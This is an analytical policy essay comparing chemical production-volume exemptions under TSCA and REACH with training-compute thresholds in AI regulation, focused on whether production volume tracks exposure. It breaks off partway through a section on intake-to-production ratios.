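# Production-volume exemptions for chemicals and training-compute thresholds for AI models

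## Hazard, exposure and the use of quantity as a trigger

Production-volume exemptions in chemical law reduce a company's duties when it makes or imports only a small mass of a substance in a year. Training-compute thresholds in AI law add to a developer's duties when it trains a model with a very large amount of computation. Both base legal duties on a quantity, although the underlying concern is harm, such as sick workers, polluted rivers, or a model that helps somebody attack a computer network. Lawmakers use mass and computation because a company knows those figures early, often before the product exists.

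Production-volume exemptions are based on the idea that people and the environment have little contact with a chemical made in small volumes, so it poses little risk. The argument for training-compute thresholds is that more computation yields a more capable model, which could do more harm. Whether the two arguments are similar in more than outline depends on which part of risk, hazard or exposure, each quantity reflects.

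### Hazard, exposure and risk

Risk assessors distinguish between "hazard" and "risk", which everyday speech treats as synonyms. A *hazard* is the capacity of a thing to do harm, whether or not anyone is in contact with it. *Exposure* is the contact that people or the environment have with the thing, including how many are exposed, to how much, and for how long. *Risk* is the combination of hazard and exposure. The European Environment Agency's *Introduction to Risk Assessment Concepts* gives the example of an acid that may corrode skin. The acid poses a risk to health only if people come into contact with it. If it is heavily diluted when they do, the risk is minimal, although the hazardous property of the chemical has not changed.

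Agencies word these definitions differently, and Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) acknowledges that no standard wording exists. In *Why a tiger is a hazard, but not necessarily a risk*, BfR defines risk as the likelihood and severity of harm to health. In *About Risk Assessment*, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) says risk depends on how much of a substance is present in the soil, water or air, how much contact people or wildlife have with it, and how it affects them. The first two factors are part of exposure, and the third is part of hazard.

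Under any of these wordings, risk is more like the product of hazard and exposure than their sum. A substance that nobody is exposed to poses no risk, however toxic it is. But a small exposure guarantees a small risk only if something also limits the hazard. If risk were simply proportional to both, a substance with a tenth of another's exposure and a hundred times its toxicity would carry ten times the risk. Harm is seldom strictly proportional to dose, but the example shows that a small quantity alone does not establish a small risk.

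A full risk assessment, as BfR does it, has four stages. Assessors identify what could cause harm, describe the harm it could do, estimate how much of it people encounter, and from these work out how likely and how serious the damage would be. EPA admits that data are usually lacking for some part of an assessment, so assessors must estimate exposures and use judgment. The work is also expensive. The Swedish Chemicals Agency's *Hazard and risk assessment of chemicals* recommends starting with a simple, generic approach and refining it as resources allow.

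### Too many products, too few reviewers

The chemical side of the comparison draws on two laws. The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) is the US law under which EPA reviews new chemicals before companies may make them commercially, with a shorter review for substances made in small amounts. REACH, in force since 2007, is the EU regulation that requires companies to register chemicals and supply safety data, with more data required at higher tonnages. Before REACH, European authorities were responsible for evaluating safety, but they had no systematic information about chemicals in circulation before 1981, which were most of those on the market. Umweltbundesamt's *REACH*, an introduction by Germany's environment agency, describes the old procedure as slow and cumbersome and the new principle as "No data, no market". The regulation's preamble, published in the Official Journal of the European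 Union's *Corrigendum to Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* (2007), makes manufacturers and importers responsible for generating the data, assessing the risks and sending the results to a European agency, whereas US law leaves far more of the assessment to EPA.

EPA's *New Chemical Program Statistics Prior to June 22, 2016* lists 40,151 premanufacture notices since 1979, along with 13,267 requests for the low volume exemption. A premanufacture notice is the full notice that a company must send 90 days before making a new chemical commercially. According to an April 2025 version of EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA*, the agency issued a risk determination on about 20% of submissions before 2016 and dropped the rest after a preliminary look, which allowed those chemicals onto the market. Congress amended the law in 2016 to require a determination on every notice, which EPA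 estimates increased its workload about fivefold. Submissions have since fallen, to 404 in fiscal 2025, of which 229 requested some kind of exemption. Even so, EPA had 583 cases open at the start of November 2025.

Reviewers often know little about a new substance and may have to estimate both its hazard and people's exposure to it. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, found that TSCA did not require companies to test a new chemical before submitting it unless EPA had issued a rule requiring tests, and that companies generally did not test voluntarily. EPA therefore predicted toxicity with models that compared the new molecule with tested molecules of similar structure, but these models were not always accurate, especially for general health effects. GAO's *New Chemicals Program* (2025) describes methods that EPA still uses where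 laboratory studies or monitoring data are missing, including models that predict how much of a chemical workers will encounter.

EPA also has too few reviewers. GAO reported in February 2023 that EPA typically met the 90-day deadline for less than 10% of the premanufacture reviews it completed from 2017 through 2022. EPA gave resource constraints, including insufficient staff, as the primary reason. The American Chemistry Council's *The TSCA Backlog* (2026) lists 416 of 453 pending reviews as past the deadline on May 28, 2026, and 307 as stalled for more than a year. The Council is the industry's trade association and wants faster reviews, and its count does not separate cases waiting on EPA from cases waiting on the company. In EPA's figures for November 2025, 144 of the 446 open notices, about a third, were waiting on companies for information or a signature.

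### Sorting by proxy

An agency in this position has to decide which products to examine closely before anybody has studied them. A *proxy*, an easily measured quantity used in place of one that is hard to measure, is therefore appealing. Exposure to a new chemical can't be measured before production starts, but the company knows how many kilograms it intends to make. The REACH preamble scales data requirements to volumes "because these provide an indication of the potential for exposure". EPA made a similar argument in the Federal Register (1995) when it enlarged the low volume exemption. It said that substances made in lower quantities generally involve correspondingly lower exposures and releases, and so generally present less risk.

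In the same notice, EPA called production volume "only an indirect indicator" of exposures and releases. It also created a separate exemption for substances whose makers can show low exposure and low release directly, regardless of production volume.

Volume exemptions also have justifications unrelated to exposure. The REACH preamble limits the duty to assess risks to companies above a certain volume on economic grounds, so that they can carry the burden. In 1995, EPA judged its exemption a success by the administrative resources it took and the burden it placed on manufacturers. Both reasons could hold even if volume tracked exposure badly. Evidence about exposure therefore bears only on the safety part of the case for a volume exemption, but without it regulators would not know how much risk they were accepting in return for the savings.

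### Exemptions, triggers and two kinds of error

A *threshold* is the value of the proxy at which legal duties change. An *exemption* lifts duties below the threshold, while a *trigger* adds duties above it. The two can be equivalent on paper, since both place the heavier duty on the larger item, but they have different starting points. Under an exemption, the full duty applies to every product until its maker qualifies for relief, which under TSCA requires applying to EPA and winning its approval. Under a trigger, few duties apply until a product crosses the threshold. If the quantity is uncounted or disputed, the natural default is the full duty under an exemption and the light duty under a trigger. REACH combines the two approaches. Companies need not register a substance below a minimum quantity, and the data duties increase in steps above it. The compute thresholds in AI law are triggers.

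Any threshold on an imperfect proxy lets some dangerous items through and burdens some harmless ones. Heim and Koessler (2024) use the usual legal terms for these errors in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a paper on AI regulation. A threshold may be *underinclusive* if it is too high and *overinclusive* if it is too low.

Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 new products introduced each year are dangerous in the way people will use them, and that an agency has the staff to study 300. If it picks those 300 by lottery, it will on average catch 30 of the dangerous products, miss 70, and study 270 harmless ones unnecessarily. Now suppose it studies the 300 products with the highest value of some proxy for risk, and 60 of them are dangerous. It then misses 40 dangerous products and studies 240 harmless ones. If it raises the threshold so that only 150 products lie above it, and 40 of those are dangerous,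 it misses 60 and studies 110 harmless ones. Raising the threshold burdens fewer harmless products but misses more dangerous ones. Only a better proxy reduces both errors, and a proxy that does no better than the lottery does not sort products by risk, even if it is convenient to measure.

The harm from underinclusion falls on the people who come into contact with the product, who usually have no say in the matter. Overinclusion burdens the company first, but it can also affect others. Six of the 19 manufacturers that GAO interviewed for its 2025 report said that review delays gave existing chemicals an advantage over new ones. If the existing chemical is the more harmful of the two, delaying its replacement harms people's health as well as costing money.

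A regulator can reduce the first error by keeping some check below the threshold. EPA does this with its exemptions, and its denials suggest that the check matters. Between the 2016 amendment and November 2025, EPA completed work on 2,661 exemption applications and denied 370, or about one in seven. Most of the applications were probably for low volumes, judging by what companies submitted. A denial does not establish that a substance is dangerous, because EPA may simply have been unable to conclude that it would not present an unreasonable risk. Still, a rule based on volume alone would have exempted the low-volume substances among those 370.

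These limitations don't justify doing without thresholds. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, call them "often imperfect but necessary tools". They advise lawmakers to decide what outcome they want before designing a threshold, and to be ready to replace the metric as well as the cutoff.

### Training, compute and capability

An AI model of the kind discussed here is a very large set of numerical values, called parameters, arranged in a structure called an architecture. To train it, developers repeatedly run large amounts of data through the model, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to improve its performance. The result is a general-purpose system with uses ranging from writing software to analyzing scientific data. *Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, usually measured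 in floating-point operations (FLOP). Because this is a total, a slow computer running for months can perform as much training compute as a fast one running for days. *Capability* is what a model can do when it is well prompted, equipped and tested.

Heim and Koessler connect compute to risk in several steps. Models trained with more compute tend to have lower loss, a measure of the model's error, a pattern known as scaling laws. Lower loss tends to go with greater capability. Greater capability raises the possible harm, both because many abilities are as useful to an attacker as to anyone else and because people can be expected to use a more capable model more widely and rely on it more. Each step is only a tendency, so the uncertainty accumulates. Heim and Koessler call compute a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk.

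Heim and Koessler still defend using training compute as a trigger, largely because a developer can estimate it before training starts and calculate it before release, whereas nobody can test a model's capabilities before the model exists. They would use compute as an initial filter to identify models that deserve closer scrutiny, and would generally choose lasting precautions based on the results of that scrutiny.

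EPA faces a similar problem with a new chemical, because it can get a figure for quantity early but not for the exposure that quantity is meant to indicate. But chemical law relaxes duties for low-volume chemicals because they are expected to cause less exposure, while AI law adds duties for models trained with large amounts of compute because they are expected to be more capable. Few authors have asked whether the first practice supports the second. Is production volume a proxy for exposure in the way that lawmakers take training compute to be a proxy for capability, and does the answer justify similar rules?

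## How chemical law scales duties to quantity

TSCA and REACH tie many duties to quantity, but both also contain some rules that apply regardless of quantity. Both laws ease requirements for companies that can show that almost nobody will come into contact with the substance.

### The low volume exemption

Suppose a company plans to make 6,000 kilograms a year of a new additive for industrial gear oil. Except for chemicals made for research, TSCA has no minimum quantity for new chemicals, so the company must either file a premanufacture notice or qualify for an exemption. Because it will make no more than 10,000 kilograms a year, it can apply for the low volume exemption. The current rule is 40 CFR 723.50, which appears in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations.

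The company applies at least 30 days before production starts, using the same form as for a premanufacture notice. It describes the substance, its impurities and byproducts, the intended uses and the manufacturing sites. It submits any test data it already has but does not have to run new tests. It can also leave out figures on worker exposure and environmental releases that it doesn't know and can't readily get. EPA then generally substitutes "bounding estimates", which are higher than the exposure of even the most exposed people, so an applicant with little exposure data faces a more pessimistic assessment. EPA typically spends two or three days checking that the application is complete, and the 30-day review period does not begin if something is missing.

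EPA assesses the additive as if the company were going to make the full 10,000 kilograms a year, unless the company ticks a box that binds it to a lower figure. Suppose EPA expects 1% of the additive to end up in the river beside the plant. That would be 100 kilograms a year at the assumed volume and 60 kilograms at the planned one. If EPA would be worried by anything above 80 kilograms, the binding figure could determine whether it grants the exemption. But the company would lose some flexibility. According to EPA's guide for applicants, *Low Volume Exemption for New Chemical Review under TSCA*, a company that has bound itself to less than 10,000 kilograms must request a modification 30 days before it exceeds its own figure.

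Even at a small volume, a substance is ineligible if EPA determines that it "may cause" serious acute effects, serious chronic effects or significant environmental effects under the anticipated conditions of manufacture, use and disposal. Serious acute effects include disease likely to kill, disfigure or incapacitate someone after a short exposure. Serious chronic effects include cancer and birth defects. Significant environmental effects include the expected loss of any members of an endangered species. EPA must also consider impurities, byproducts and whatever the substance turns into in the body or the environment. It also rejects an application if questions about toxicity or exposure would take more than 30 days to answer. The company can then file a premanufacture notice, or apply again with changes that meet EPA's concerns.

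Exempt substances still go through a review, but it is shorter and based on less information. The grounds for refusal are meant to keep out the worst hazards. How well they work depends on what EPA can learn in 30 days from the company's existing data and from predictions based on similar molecules. A substance could pass because nobody has studied its long-term toxicity and nothing in its structure suggests a hazard.

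EPA often takes longer than 30 days to review a low volume exemption. Beveridge & Diamond, a law firm that advises chemical companies, reports in its *TSCA Mid Year Update* (2026) that EPA exceeded this period in 2026, and the firm expects it to continue doing so. The backlog of new-chemical submissions had barely shrunk by June 1, 2026, when it stood at 571. Even when a review is late, the company may not start production until EPA notifies it that the substance qualifies, so delays make the exemption less valuable to the company.

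### Conditions that outlast the review

The approval covers the additive as the company described it, including its uses, its manufacturing site and the measures for controlling exposure and release. If the company told EPA that it would make a non-volatile liquid, it generally can't switch to a powder that workers could inhale. It needs a new approval before it makes the additive for another use or drops one of the controls. The company can move production to a new site without asking first if individual workers there will have no more exposure than at the old site, and if the new site either releases nothing to surface water or keeps the concentration there at or below one part per billion (or a higher level that EPA has approved). It must then tell EPA within 30 days of starting production at the new site.

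These conditions extend to the company's customers. The company must tell the gear-oil makers what they may use the additive for and what controls they need. If it learns that one of them is breaking the restrictions, it must either stop supplying that customer or notify the customer within five working days and get a written assurance of compliance within another fifteen. After a further violation, it must cut off supply and report the customer to EPA.

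EPA can also reverse its decision after the initial 30 days. The company has 15 working days to pass on any new information suggesting that the additive may not qualify. If EPA then decides that it doesn't, the company can continue production while it files a premanufacture notice, provided it acted in good faith. Otherwise, it must stop within seven days. EPA can therefore correct mistakes from its initial review, but someone has to produce the new information, and the exemption doesn't require the company to look for it.

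### Substances that are ineligible at any volume

In December 2024 EPA amended the rule to exclude per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances (PFAS), a large family of fluorine-containing chemicals, many of which break down extremely slowly in the environment. The rule defines PFAS as substances that contain at least one of three molecular structures. One of these is a carbon atom with two fluorine atoms, joined to another carbon atom with at least one. A new substance with any of the three structures is ineligible even if the company wants to make only ten grams a year in a sealed reactor, though the company can still file a premanufacture notice.

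The rule is less absolute for other persistent, bioaccumulative and toxic (PBT) substances, which break down slowly, build up in living things and poison them. EPA excludes them only where it anticipates releases to the environment and potentially unreasonable exposures, so a PBT substance in a well-contained process can still qualify.

An annual volume limit works poorly for persistent substances because it restricts how much a company adds each year, not how much accumulates. If a company releases 1,000 kilograms a year of a substance that never breaks down, 20,000 kilograms will be in the environment after twenty years, even though the company never came near the limit. Excluding PFAS from low volume exemptions is also a large change from EPA's earlier practice. According to JD Supra's *House Subcommittee Holds Hearing on Legislation to Modernize TSCA*, a witness named Woodruff testified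 in January 2026 that EPA had approved these exemptions for more than 600 PFAS.

### An exemption based on exposure

The same EPA rule includes a separate exemption for low release and exposure, known as LoREX. A company can use it at any production volume, provided that contact with the substance will be very low from manufacture to disposal. EPA's *Low Releases and Low Exposures (LoREX) Exemption for New Chemicals Review* explains that EPA also wanted to reward companies for designing processes that release less.

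The criteria in eCFR are strict. Consumers and the general public must have no skin contact with the substance and must not inhale it, except from incineration, for which the limit is an annual average of 1 microgram per cubic metre of air. Workers must not touch or inhale it either, though the company can satisfy this criterion with adequate controls, such as suitable gloves or ventilation. The concentration in surface water must not exceed one part per billion unless EPA has approved a higher one based on scientific data. Exposure through drinking water must normally not exceed 1 milligram a year. The company must not release the substance to land or groundwater, or send it to a landfill, unless it has satisfied EPA that the substance will barely migrate into groundwater.

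The two water limits are roughly consistent. One part per billion is about one microgram per litre, so a person who drank two litres a day from a stream at that concentration would take in about 0.73 milligrams a year, a little under the drinking-water limit.

How much a company can release under these limits depends on where it is. A stream that carries 10 million litres a day reaches one part per billion with a daily release of 10 grams, while a river that carries a billion litres a day reaches it with a kilogram. A production-volume limit would treat plants at the two sites the same.

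The air limit allows much larger releases. To estimate the concentration, the company multiplies its daily release in kilograms by the number of release days in a year and then by 0.00000968. The result reaches the limit of 1 microgram per cubic metre at an annual release of about 103,000 kilograms, more than ten times the amount a company may produce under the low volume exemption. A company releasing that much would still have to meet every other criterion and pass EPA's review.

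The gear-oil company might prefer either exemption, depending on its customers. If only factories with good controls use the oil, LoREX would let production grow without a fixed limit. If shops also sell the oil to hobbyists who will get it on their hands, the company can't use LoREX, but it can still get the low volume exemption if EPA finds no unacceptable risk. LoREX also requires the company to know more about what happens to the substance and to control it more closely. The company may sell only to customers who agree in writing not to pass the additive on until it has reacted, become part of a solid article or otherwise reached a form in which contact above the limits is unlikely. A company that qualifies for both exemptions has to choose one.

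LoREX is weaker on toxicity. EPA says it generally cannot review test data thoroughly within 30 days, and recommends a premanufacture notice where a substance's toxicity needs detailed study. The grounds for refusal, including the exclusion of PFAS, are the same as under the low volume exemption. But where EPA knows little about the hazard, LoREX relies on the controls working as promised, and a worker who takes off protective gloves has an exposure that the application assumed would not occur.

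### Large volume as a reason to demand tests

Under TSCA, high volume can also trigger duties. Section 4 lets EPA make companies test a chemical, and one of the grounds for doing so requires no evidence that the chemical is harmful. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Discussion Draft of Legislation to Modernize the Toxic Substances Control Act* (2026), which would amend this clause, reproduces its current wording. The clause covers a chemical that a company produces or will produce "in substantial quantities". The chemical must also enter the environment in substantial quantities or lead to significant or substantial human exposure, though a reasonable expectation of either is enough. EPA must also find that existing information is insufficient and that testing is necessary to fill the gap.

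This avoids a circular problem, in which EPA could demand tests only after finding signs of harm, but an untested chemical might never show any. When huge numbers of people are in contact with a substance, not knowing whether it is toxic is itself a good reason to test it.

The act does not say how much is "substantial". In *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. EPA* (1990), the industry challenged an EPA rule requiring tests of cumene, a chemical used mainly to make phenol and acetone. The US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit sent the matter back to EPA because the agency had not explained the standard it used to judge that the releases of cumene and the potential human exposure were substantial.

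In a 1993 policy statement, EPA set the threshold for substantial production at one million pounds a year, or about 454,000 kilograms. A release is substantial at one million pounds a year or 10% of production, whichever is lower. Human exposure is substantial if it affects 100,000 members of the general population, 10,000 consumers or 1,000 workers. EPA may treat lower exposures as significant in particular cases.

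The production figure is about 45 times the limit for the low volume exemption. Between the two, volume neither shortens the review of a new chemical nor helps EPA to demand tests. TSCA also treats volume as a better sign of low exposure than of high exposure. A small volume alone entitles a company to apply for the lighter review, with no evidence that exposure will be low. But if a company makes five million pounds a year of something that never leaves a closed reactor, EPA can't demand tests on the basis of volume alone, because it also needs evidence of release or exposure.

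### One substance on the REACH ladder

REACH requires more data from a manufacturer or importer as its annual tonnage rises through four bands. Each band adds to the requirements of the bands below it. Article 12 of *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006), the legal text of REACH, states which annexes apply in each band, and the annexes list the tests.

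Suppose the gear-oil company starts making 800 kilograms of its additive a year in Europe. The company doesn't have to register the substance, because it makes less than one tonne a year. To make the same amount in the United States, it would at least have to apply for an exemption and get EPA's approval.

At one tonne a year, the company must register and supply the information in Annex VII. Much of it concerns physical and chemical properties, such as melting point, solubility in water and flammability. The toxicity tests cover skin and eye irritation, skin allergy, mutations in bacteria, and the effects of a single swallowed dose. The company also tests the additive on water fleas and algae and finds out whether it biodegrades readily. None of these tests involves giving an animal a small dose every day for weeks. A substance that slowly damages the liver could therefore go undetected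 in this band, unless the company already had relevant evidence, which it would have to submit.

The lowest band has a lighter requirement for "phase-in" substances, which are broadly those already on the European market under the older rules. Their manufacturers have to supply only the physical and chemical information unless the substance meets one of two criteria in Annex III. The first covers substances that are likely to be in the more serious categories of carcinogens, mutagens and reproductive toxicants, or to be either persistent, bioaccumulative and toxic (PBT) or very persistent and very bioaccumulative. The second covers substances with dispersed uses, particularly in consumer products, that are likely to meet the criteria for any health or environmental hazard class. The additive is new, so the company has to supply everything in Annex VII.

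Under the Annex III criteria, a suspected carcinogen needs the full set of tests however people use it, whereas a suspected irritant needs them only if its use is widespread. REACH therefore requires less evidence about exposure as the suspected hazard gets worse. But somebody has to suspect the hazard first, usually from computer predictions or existing data, and suspicion is least reliable for substances with little data.

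When production reaches 10 tonnes, Annex VIII applies. The company must also study repeated doses, usually over 28 days, and screen for effects on reproduction and development. It must test for genetic damage in mammalian cells, acute toxicity by a second route such as inhalation, and short-term toxicity to fish. It must also examine how the additive reacts with water, binds to soil and affects the microbes in sewage treatment.

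Ten tonnes is also the point at which the company must assess the additive's chemical safety and document the assessment in a chemical safety report. The assessment starts with the additive's hazards. If the additive belongs to any of the listed hazard classes, or is PBT or very persistent and very bioaccumulative, the company must also estimate exposure for each use and show how users can control the risk. REACH generally doesn't require a manufacturer to consider hazard and exposure together below 10 tonnes. The US low volume exemption has the same 10-tonne limit. A company making nine tonnes would have to run the Annex VII tests in Europe, but in the United States it could submit whatever data it already had. However, EPA would assess the risk of those nine tonnes itself before production started, while REACH would not require a safety report.

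At 100 tonnes, the company must add the studies in Annex IX. They include a 90-day repeated-dose study, a study of developmental toxicity before birth in one animal species, and long-term tests on fish and water fleas. The company also has to find out how the additive breaks down in water, soil and sediment, whether it accumulates in aquatic animals, and how toxic it is to soil organisms. From this band on, the company submits testing proposals for any of these studies it doesn't already have. The European Chemicals Agency examines the proposals before the company starts testing, partly to avoid unnecessary experiments on animals.

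At 1,000 tonnes, Annex X adds a developmental study in a second species and an extended one-generation reproductive study. It also adds long-term tests on soil organisms, sediment organisms and, where appropriate, birds. A cancer study isn't automatic even at this tonnage, but the company may have to do one if there are signs that the substance could cause mutations or tumours and either its use is widespread or human exposure is frequent or prolonged.

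Article 12 requires the company to inform the agency immediately when its volume reaches the next threshold, and to say what additional information it will need. But the tests follow the growth in production, so users may have been handling more than 100 tonnes a year by the time the 90-day study is finished.

REACH also has a partial counterpart to LoREX in the United States. Subject to some further requirements, Annex XI lets a company omit the repeated-dose and reproductive tests in Annex VIII, and the studies in Annexes IX and X, if it demonstrates in its chemical safety report that exposure is absent or insignificant or that it handles the substance under strictly controlled conditions. Under both rules, good evidence about exposure can therefore exempt a company from some duties that its volume would otherwise trigger.

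### REACH duties that ignore tonnage

Some of the strongest powers in REACH have no tonnage threshold. The EU can restrict or ban a substance that poses an unacceptable risk, and the restriction binds a company that makes 50 kilograms as well as one that makes 50,000 tonnes. Companies also need authorisation to use "substances of very high concern", such as carcinogens and persistent, bioaccumulative and toxic (PBT) substances, once these are on the authorisation list and a cut-off date has passed. Some uses, including research, are exempt.

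Several duties to pass on information apply whatever the quantity supplied. A supplier of a hazardous substance must provide a safety data sheet. A supplier of an article, such as a cable or a sofa, must tell its business customers, and any consumer who asks, if the article contains more than 0.1% by weight of a listed substance of very high concern.

In these parts of the law, hazard triggers duties, as tonnage does in registration. But authorities usually need data before they can restrict or list a substance, and registration is one of the main sources of data. Authorities can in principle use all these powers on a dangerous substance that stays below one tonne per company, but REACH does little to ensure that anyone discovers it is dangerous.

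### Proposals to change the rules

Both laws came close to revision in 2026. In the United States, the expiry of EPA's authority to charge fees under TSCA prompted the proposed changes. The law firm Wiley Rein's *Proposed TSCA Amendments* (2026) compares two discussion drafts, one released by a House subcommittee on January 15 and the other by a Senate committee on February 26. Neither chamber had formally introduced a bill by March 24.

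The House draft's changes to new-chemical reviews don't mention the 10,000-kilogram limit. They would add an exemption for substances that a competent regulator in another member country of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, has approved for the same uses. EPA would have to presume that such a substance poses no unreasonable risk unless evidence showed otherwise. The draft would also require EPA to invite applications every year for new exemptions under section 5(h)(4), the legal basis for the low volume exemption and LoREX. It would also make it harder for EPA to require testing because of a chemical's volume. EPA would have to show both a substantial release to the environment and significant or substantial human exposure, whereas either is now enough.

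The House draft would also limit parts of EPA's review to the uses the applicant identifies. According to JD Supra, Woodruff objected at the January hearing because EPA now has to consider all reasonably foreseeable uses. The objection is stronger for premanufacture notices than for the existing exemptions. A holder of a low volume exemption can't change the use without going back to EPA, so a review of the listed uses covers most lawful uses. A premanufacture notice doesn't by itself restrict later uses.

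The Senate Environment and Public Works Committee's *TSCA Discussion Draft One Pager* proposes four tiers of review that separate well-known chemistries from novel ones. It also proposes a "stewardship pathway", in which a manufacturer assesses safety in advance using EPA's methods and accepts enforceable duties along the supply chain, while EPA looks only at the intended uses. The pathway resembles the binding conditions of today's exemptions more than a volume limit. Bob Sussman, a former EPA official who now represents environmental and public health groups, said the draft would create several new ways around full review, according to Inside EPA's *Senate TSCA Draft Expands New Chemical Review Waivers, Sussman Says* (2026).

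Volume came up at the Senate hearing on March 4. Bergeson & Campbell's *Senate Committee Examines Draft TSCA Legislation, Focusing on New Chemical Review* reports that David Isaacs of the Semiconductor Industry Association noted that chipmaking typically uses low volumes of chemicals. But he asked EPA to consider the industry's specific conditions of use and actual exposure, which is closer to the reasoning behind LoREX. Bergeson & Campbell is a law firm whose own director of chemistry testified at the hearing for an industry coalition. Michal Freedhoff, who ran EPA's chemicals office under President Biden, supported some of the draft's ideas for faster review but warned that other language could prevent EPA from getting the data it needs. She also said that about a quarter of EPA's staff had left in the past year.

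As the midterm elections approached, Congress postponed the amendments and extended EPA's fee authority only until December 11, 2026, according to *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority* (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026). The elections gave Democrats control of both chambers from January 2027. On November 12, Aidala (2026) wrote in *The "Blue Tsunami" Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters* that the outgoing Congress might still renew the fees but probably would not make more substantive changes to TSCA. The low volume exemption and LoREX therefore remain as EPA amended them in December 2024.

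The European revision had been pending for longer. The European Commission announced it in its 2020 chemicals strategy, which included a plan to identify all carcinogens made in or imported into the EU, regardless of volume and therefore of tonnage band. According to the Council of the European Union, the revision's aims also include better identification of the most hazardous substances, better registration files and stricter import controls. In September 2025 the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of the Commission's proposals, rejected a first version. On April 27, 2026 Environment Commissioner Jessika Roswall told the European Parliament that the Commission would not issue the proposal because companies needed legal certainty. National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026) gives this account.

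Smaller changes are still possible. *REACH revision abandoned* (2026), a note from pinfa, an association of flame-retardant producers, says the Commission is looking at ways to simplify REACH through comitology, a procedure that involves the member states but not the European Parliament. REACH allows amendments to its annexes by such a procedure, so the tests required in each band could change without a new law. The thresholds of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes are in the regulation's articles, so moving them would require the full legislative process that the Commission has declined to start.

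## Does production volume track exposure?

The low volume exemption and the REACH tonnage bands are based on the same reasoning. If companies make less of a substance, less of it escapes into air, water and people's homes. Fewer people are then exposed to it, or they receive lower doses, so the risk is lower. This is plausible for a single substance whose uses stay the same. But a volume threshold applies the same cutoff to substances that can differ in how people use them, how much escapes and how toxic they are.

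EPA relied on this reasoning in 1995, when it raised the limit for the low volume exemption from 1,000 to 10,000 kilograms a year. It based the exposure assessment in its Federal Register notice largely on what companies had reported about their new chemicals. EPA concluded that a low volume limits the potential for exposure, but that significant exposures could still occur at either limit. The figures in the assessment help explain why EPA called volume "only an indirect indicator".

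### How much escapes

A factory that makes a chemical usually loses very little of it. EPA found that manufacturing released an average of 0.08% of production to water, with an upper bound of 0.4%, and even less to air. Businesses that process the chemical or use it industrially can lose far more. In some of these operations, 0.3% to 25% of the production volume ended up in water. For some consumer products, such as detergents, all of it did.

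For a substance made at 10,000 kilograms a year, average manufacturing would release 8 kilograms to water, while the processing and industrial uses would release between 30 kilograms (0.3%) and 2,500 kilograms (25%). A company that releases 0.3% would have to make about 830,000 kilograms a year to release as much as a company that makes 10,000 kilograms and releases 25%. That volume is more than 80 times the exemption limit and nearly twice what EPA considers substantial when it requires testing.

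EPA also estimated concentrations in a stream that receives waste from a single site processing 10,000 kilograms, assuming typical dilution. The estimates ranged from less than 0.5 to 5,200 parts per billion. The same volume could therefore produce a concentration below the LoREX limit of one part per billion or one 5,200 times that limit.

EPA judged environmental exposure to the detergent additives insignificant, even though all of the additives went down the drain, because the total volume was small, the releases were spread over a wide area and each product contained little of the chemical.

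Arnot, Brown and colleagues (2012), in *Prioritizing Chemicals and Data Requirements for Screening-Level Exposure and Risk Assessment*, modelled how 12,619 organic chemicals move after release through air, water, soil and food into the human body. They left out exposure in workplaces and from direct contact with consumer products. In the model, doubling the release of a chemical doubles the amount people take in, as the case for volume thresholds assumes. But the amount taken in per kilogram released varied about ten-million-fold among chemicals, because some break down quickly while others last long enough to reach people through food or water.

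The largest uncertainty in the estimates of actual intake was the amount released. Arnot and colleagues had to estimate this from production volumes and standard release rates, and they typically allowed for the true figure being up to 500 times higher or lower. That range was their professional judgment, but it suggests how hard it is to infer releases from production volume when nobody has measured them.

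The same model's results are also a reason to take volume seriously, because estimated releases ranged from about 5 grams to 180,000 tonnes a year, an even wider range than for intake per kilogram. A chemical released in thousands of tonnes will therefore usually reach people in larger amounts than one released in kilograms. Volume is a much weaker guide for chemicals near a threshold, where differences in use and persistence can easily outweigh a tenfold difference in production.

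### How many people, and how much each

In EPA's assessment, manufacturing exposed an average of about four workers for substances made at up to 1,000 kilograms a year, and about eight for those made at up to 10,000 kilograms. The number rose more steeply in processing and use, from 12 workers to 141. But at both levels, manufacturing workers were exposed for about five hours a day.

Depending on the type of product, the same volume of a chemical can be spread thinly over many consumers or concentrated on a few. EPA estimated that 10,000 kilograms of a fragrance in shampoo could reach 76 million people, while the same amount of a chemical in a spray adhesive could reach 98,000. That is about 0.13 grams a year for each shampoo user and 100 grams for each adhesive user. Actual doses would be smaller, since most of the chemical never enters anyone's body.

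EPA also pointed out that a chemical's concentration in a product doesn't depend on how much of the chemical the company makes. If a company makes a tenth as much fragrance, it can supply a tenth as many bottles of shampoo, but each bottle will contain as much fragrance as before. Production volume is therefore likely to change the number of consumers exposed but not each consumer's exposure.

Suppose the fragrance gives one user in 100,000 a severe allergy. With 76 million users, there would be 760 cases. Cutting production from 10,000 to 1,000 kilograms would reduce this to 76, but each remaining user would still face a risk of one in 100,000. A regulator therefore has a reason to treat the smaller product more leniently if the aim is to limit the total number of cases, but not if the aim is to keep every individual's risk below some level.

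### Comparing intake with production

The most direct way to test production volume as a proxy for exposure is to measure people's intake of various chemicals and compare it with how much companies produce. Nazaroff, Weschler and colleagues (2012) did this for nine chemicals in the United States in *Intake to Production Ratio*. Their *intake-to-production ratio* is the mass of a chemical that a population takes in divided by the mass that its economy produces or imports. They express it in parts per million (ppm), so a ratio of 1 ppm means people take in one gram for every million grams produced or imported.

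The intake estimates come from urine samples in a national survey by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The survey measures the amount of a chemical, or of a substance the body turns it into, per gram of creatinine, a waste product in urine. The average for triclosan, an antibacterial agent, was 131 micrograms. People excrete about 1.54 grams of creatinine a day, and therefore about 202 micrograms of triclosan. About 57% of the triclosan that people take in leaves the body in urine, so the average intake is 202 divided by 0.57, or about 350 micrograms a day. For chemicals that the body converts into something else, the calculation also corrects for the difference in molecular weight.

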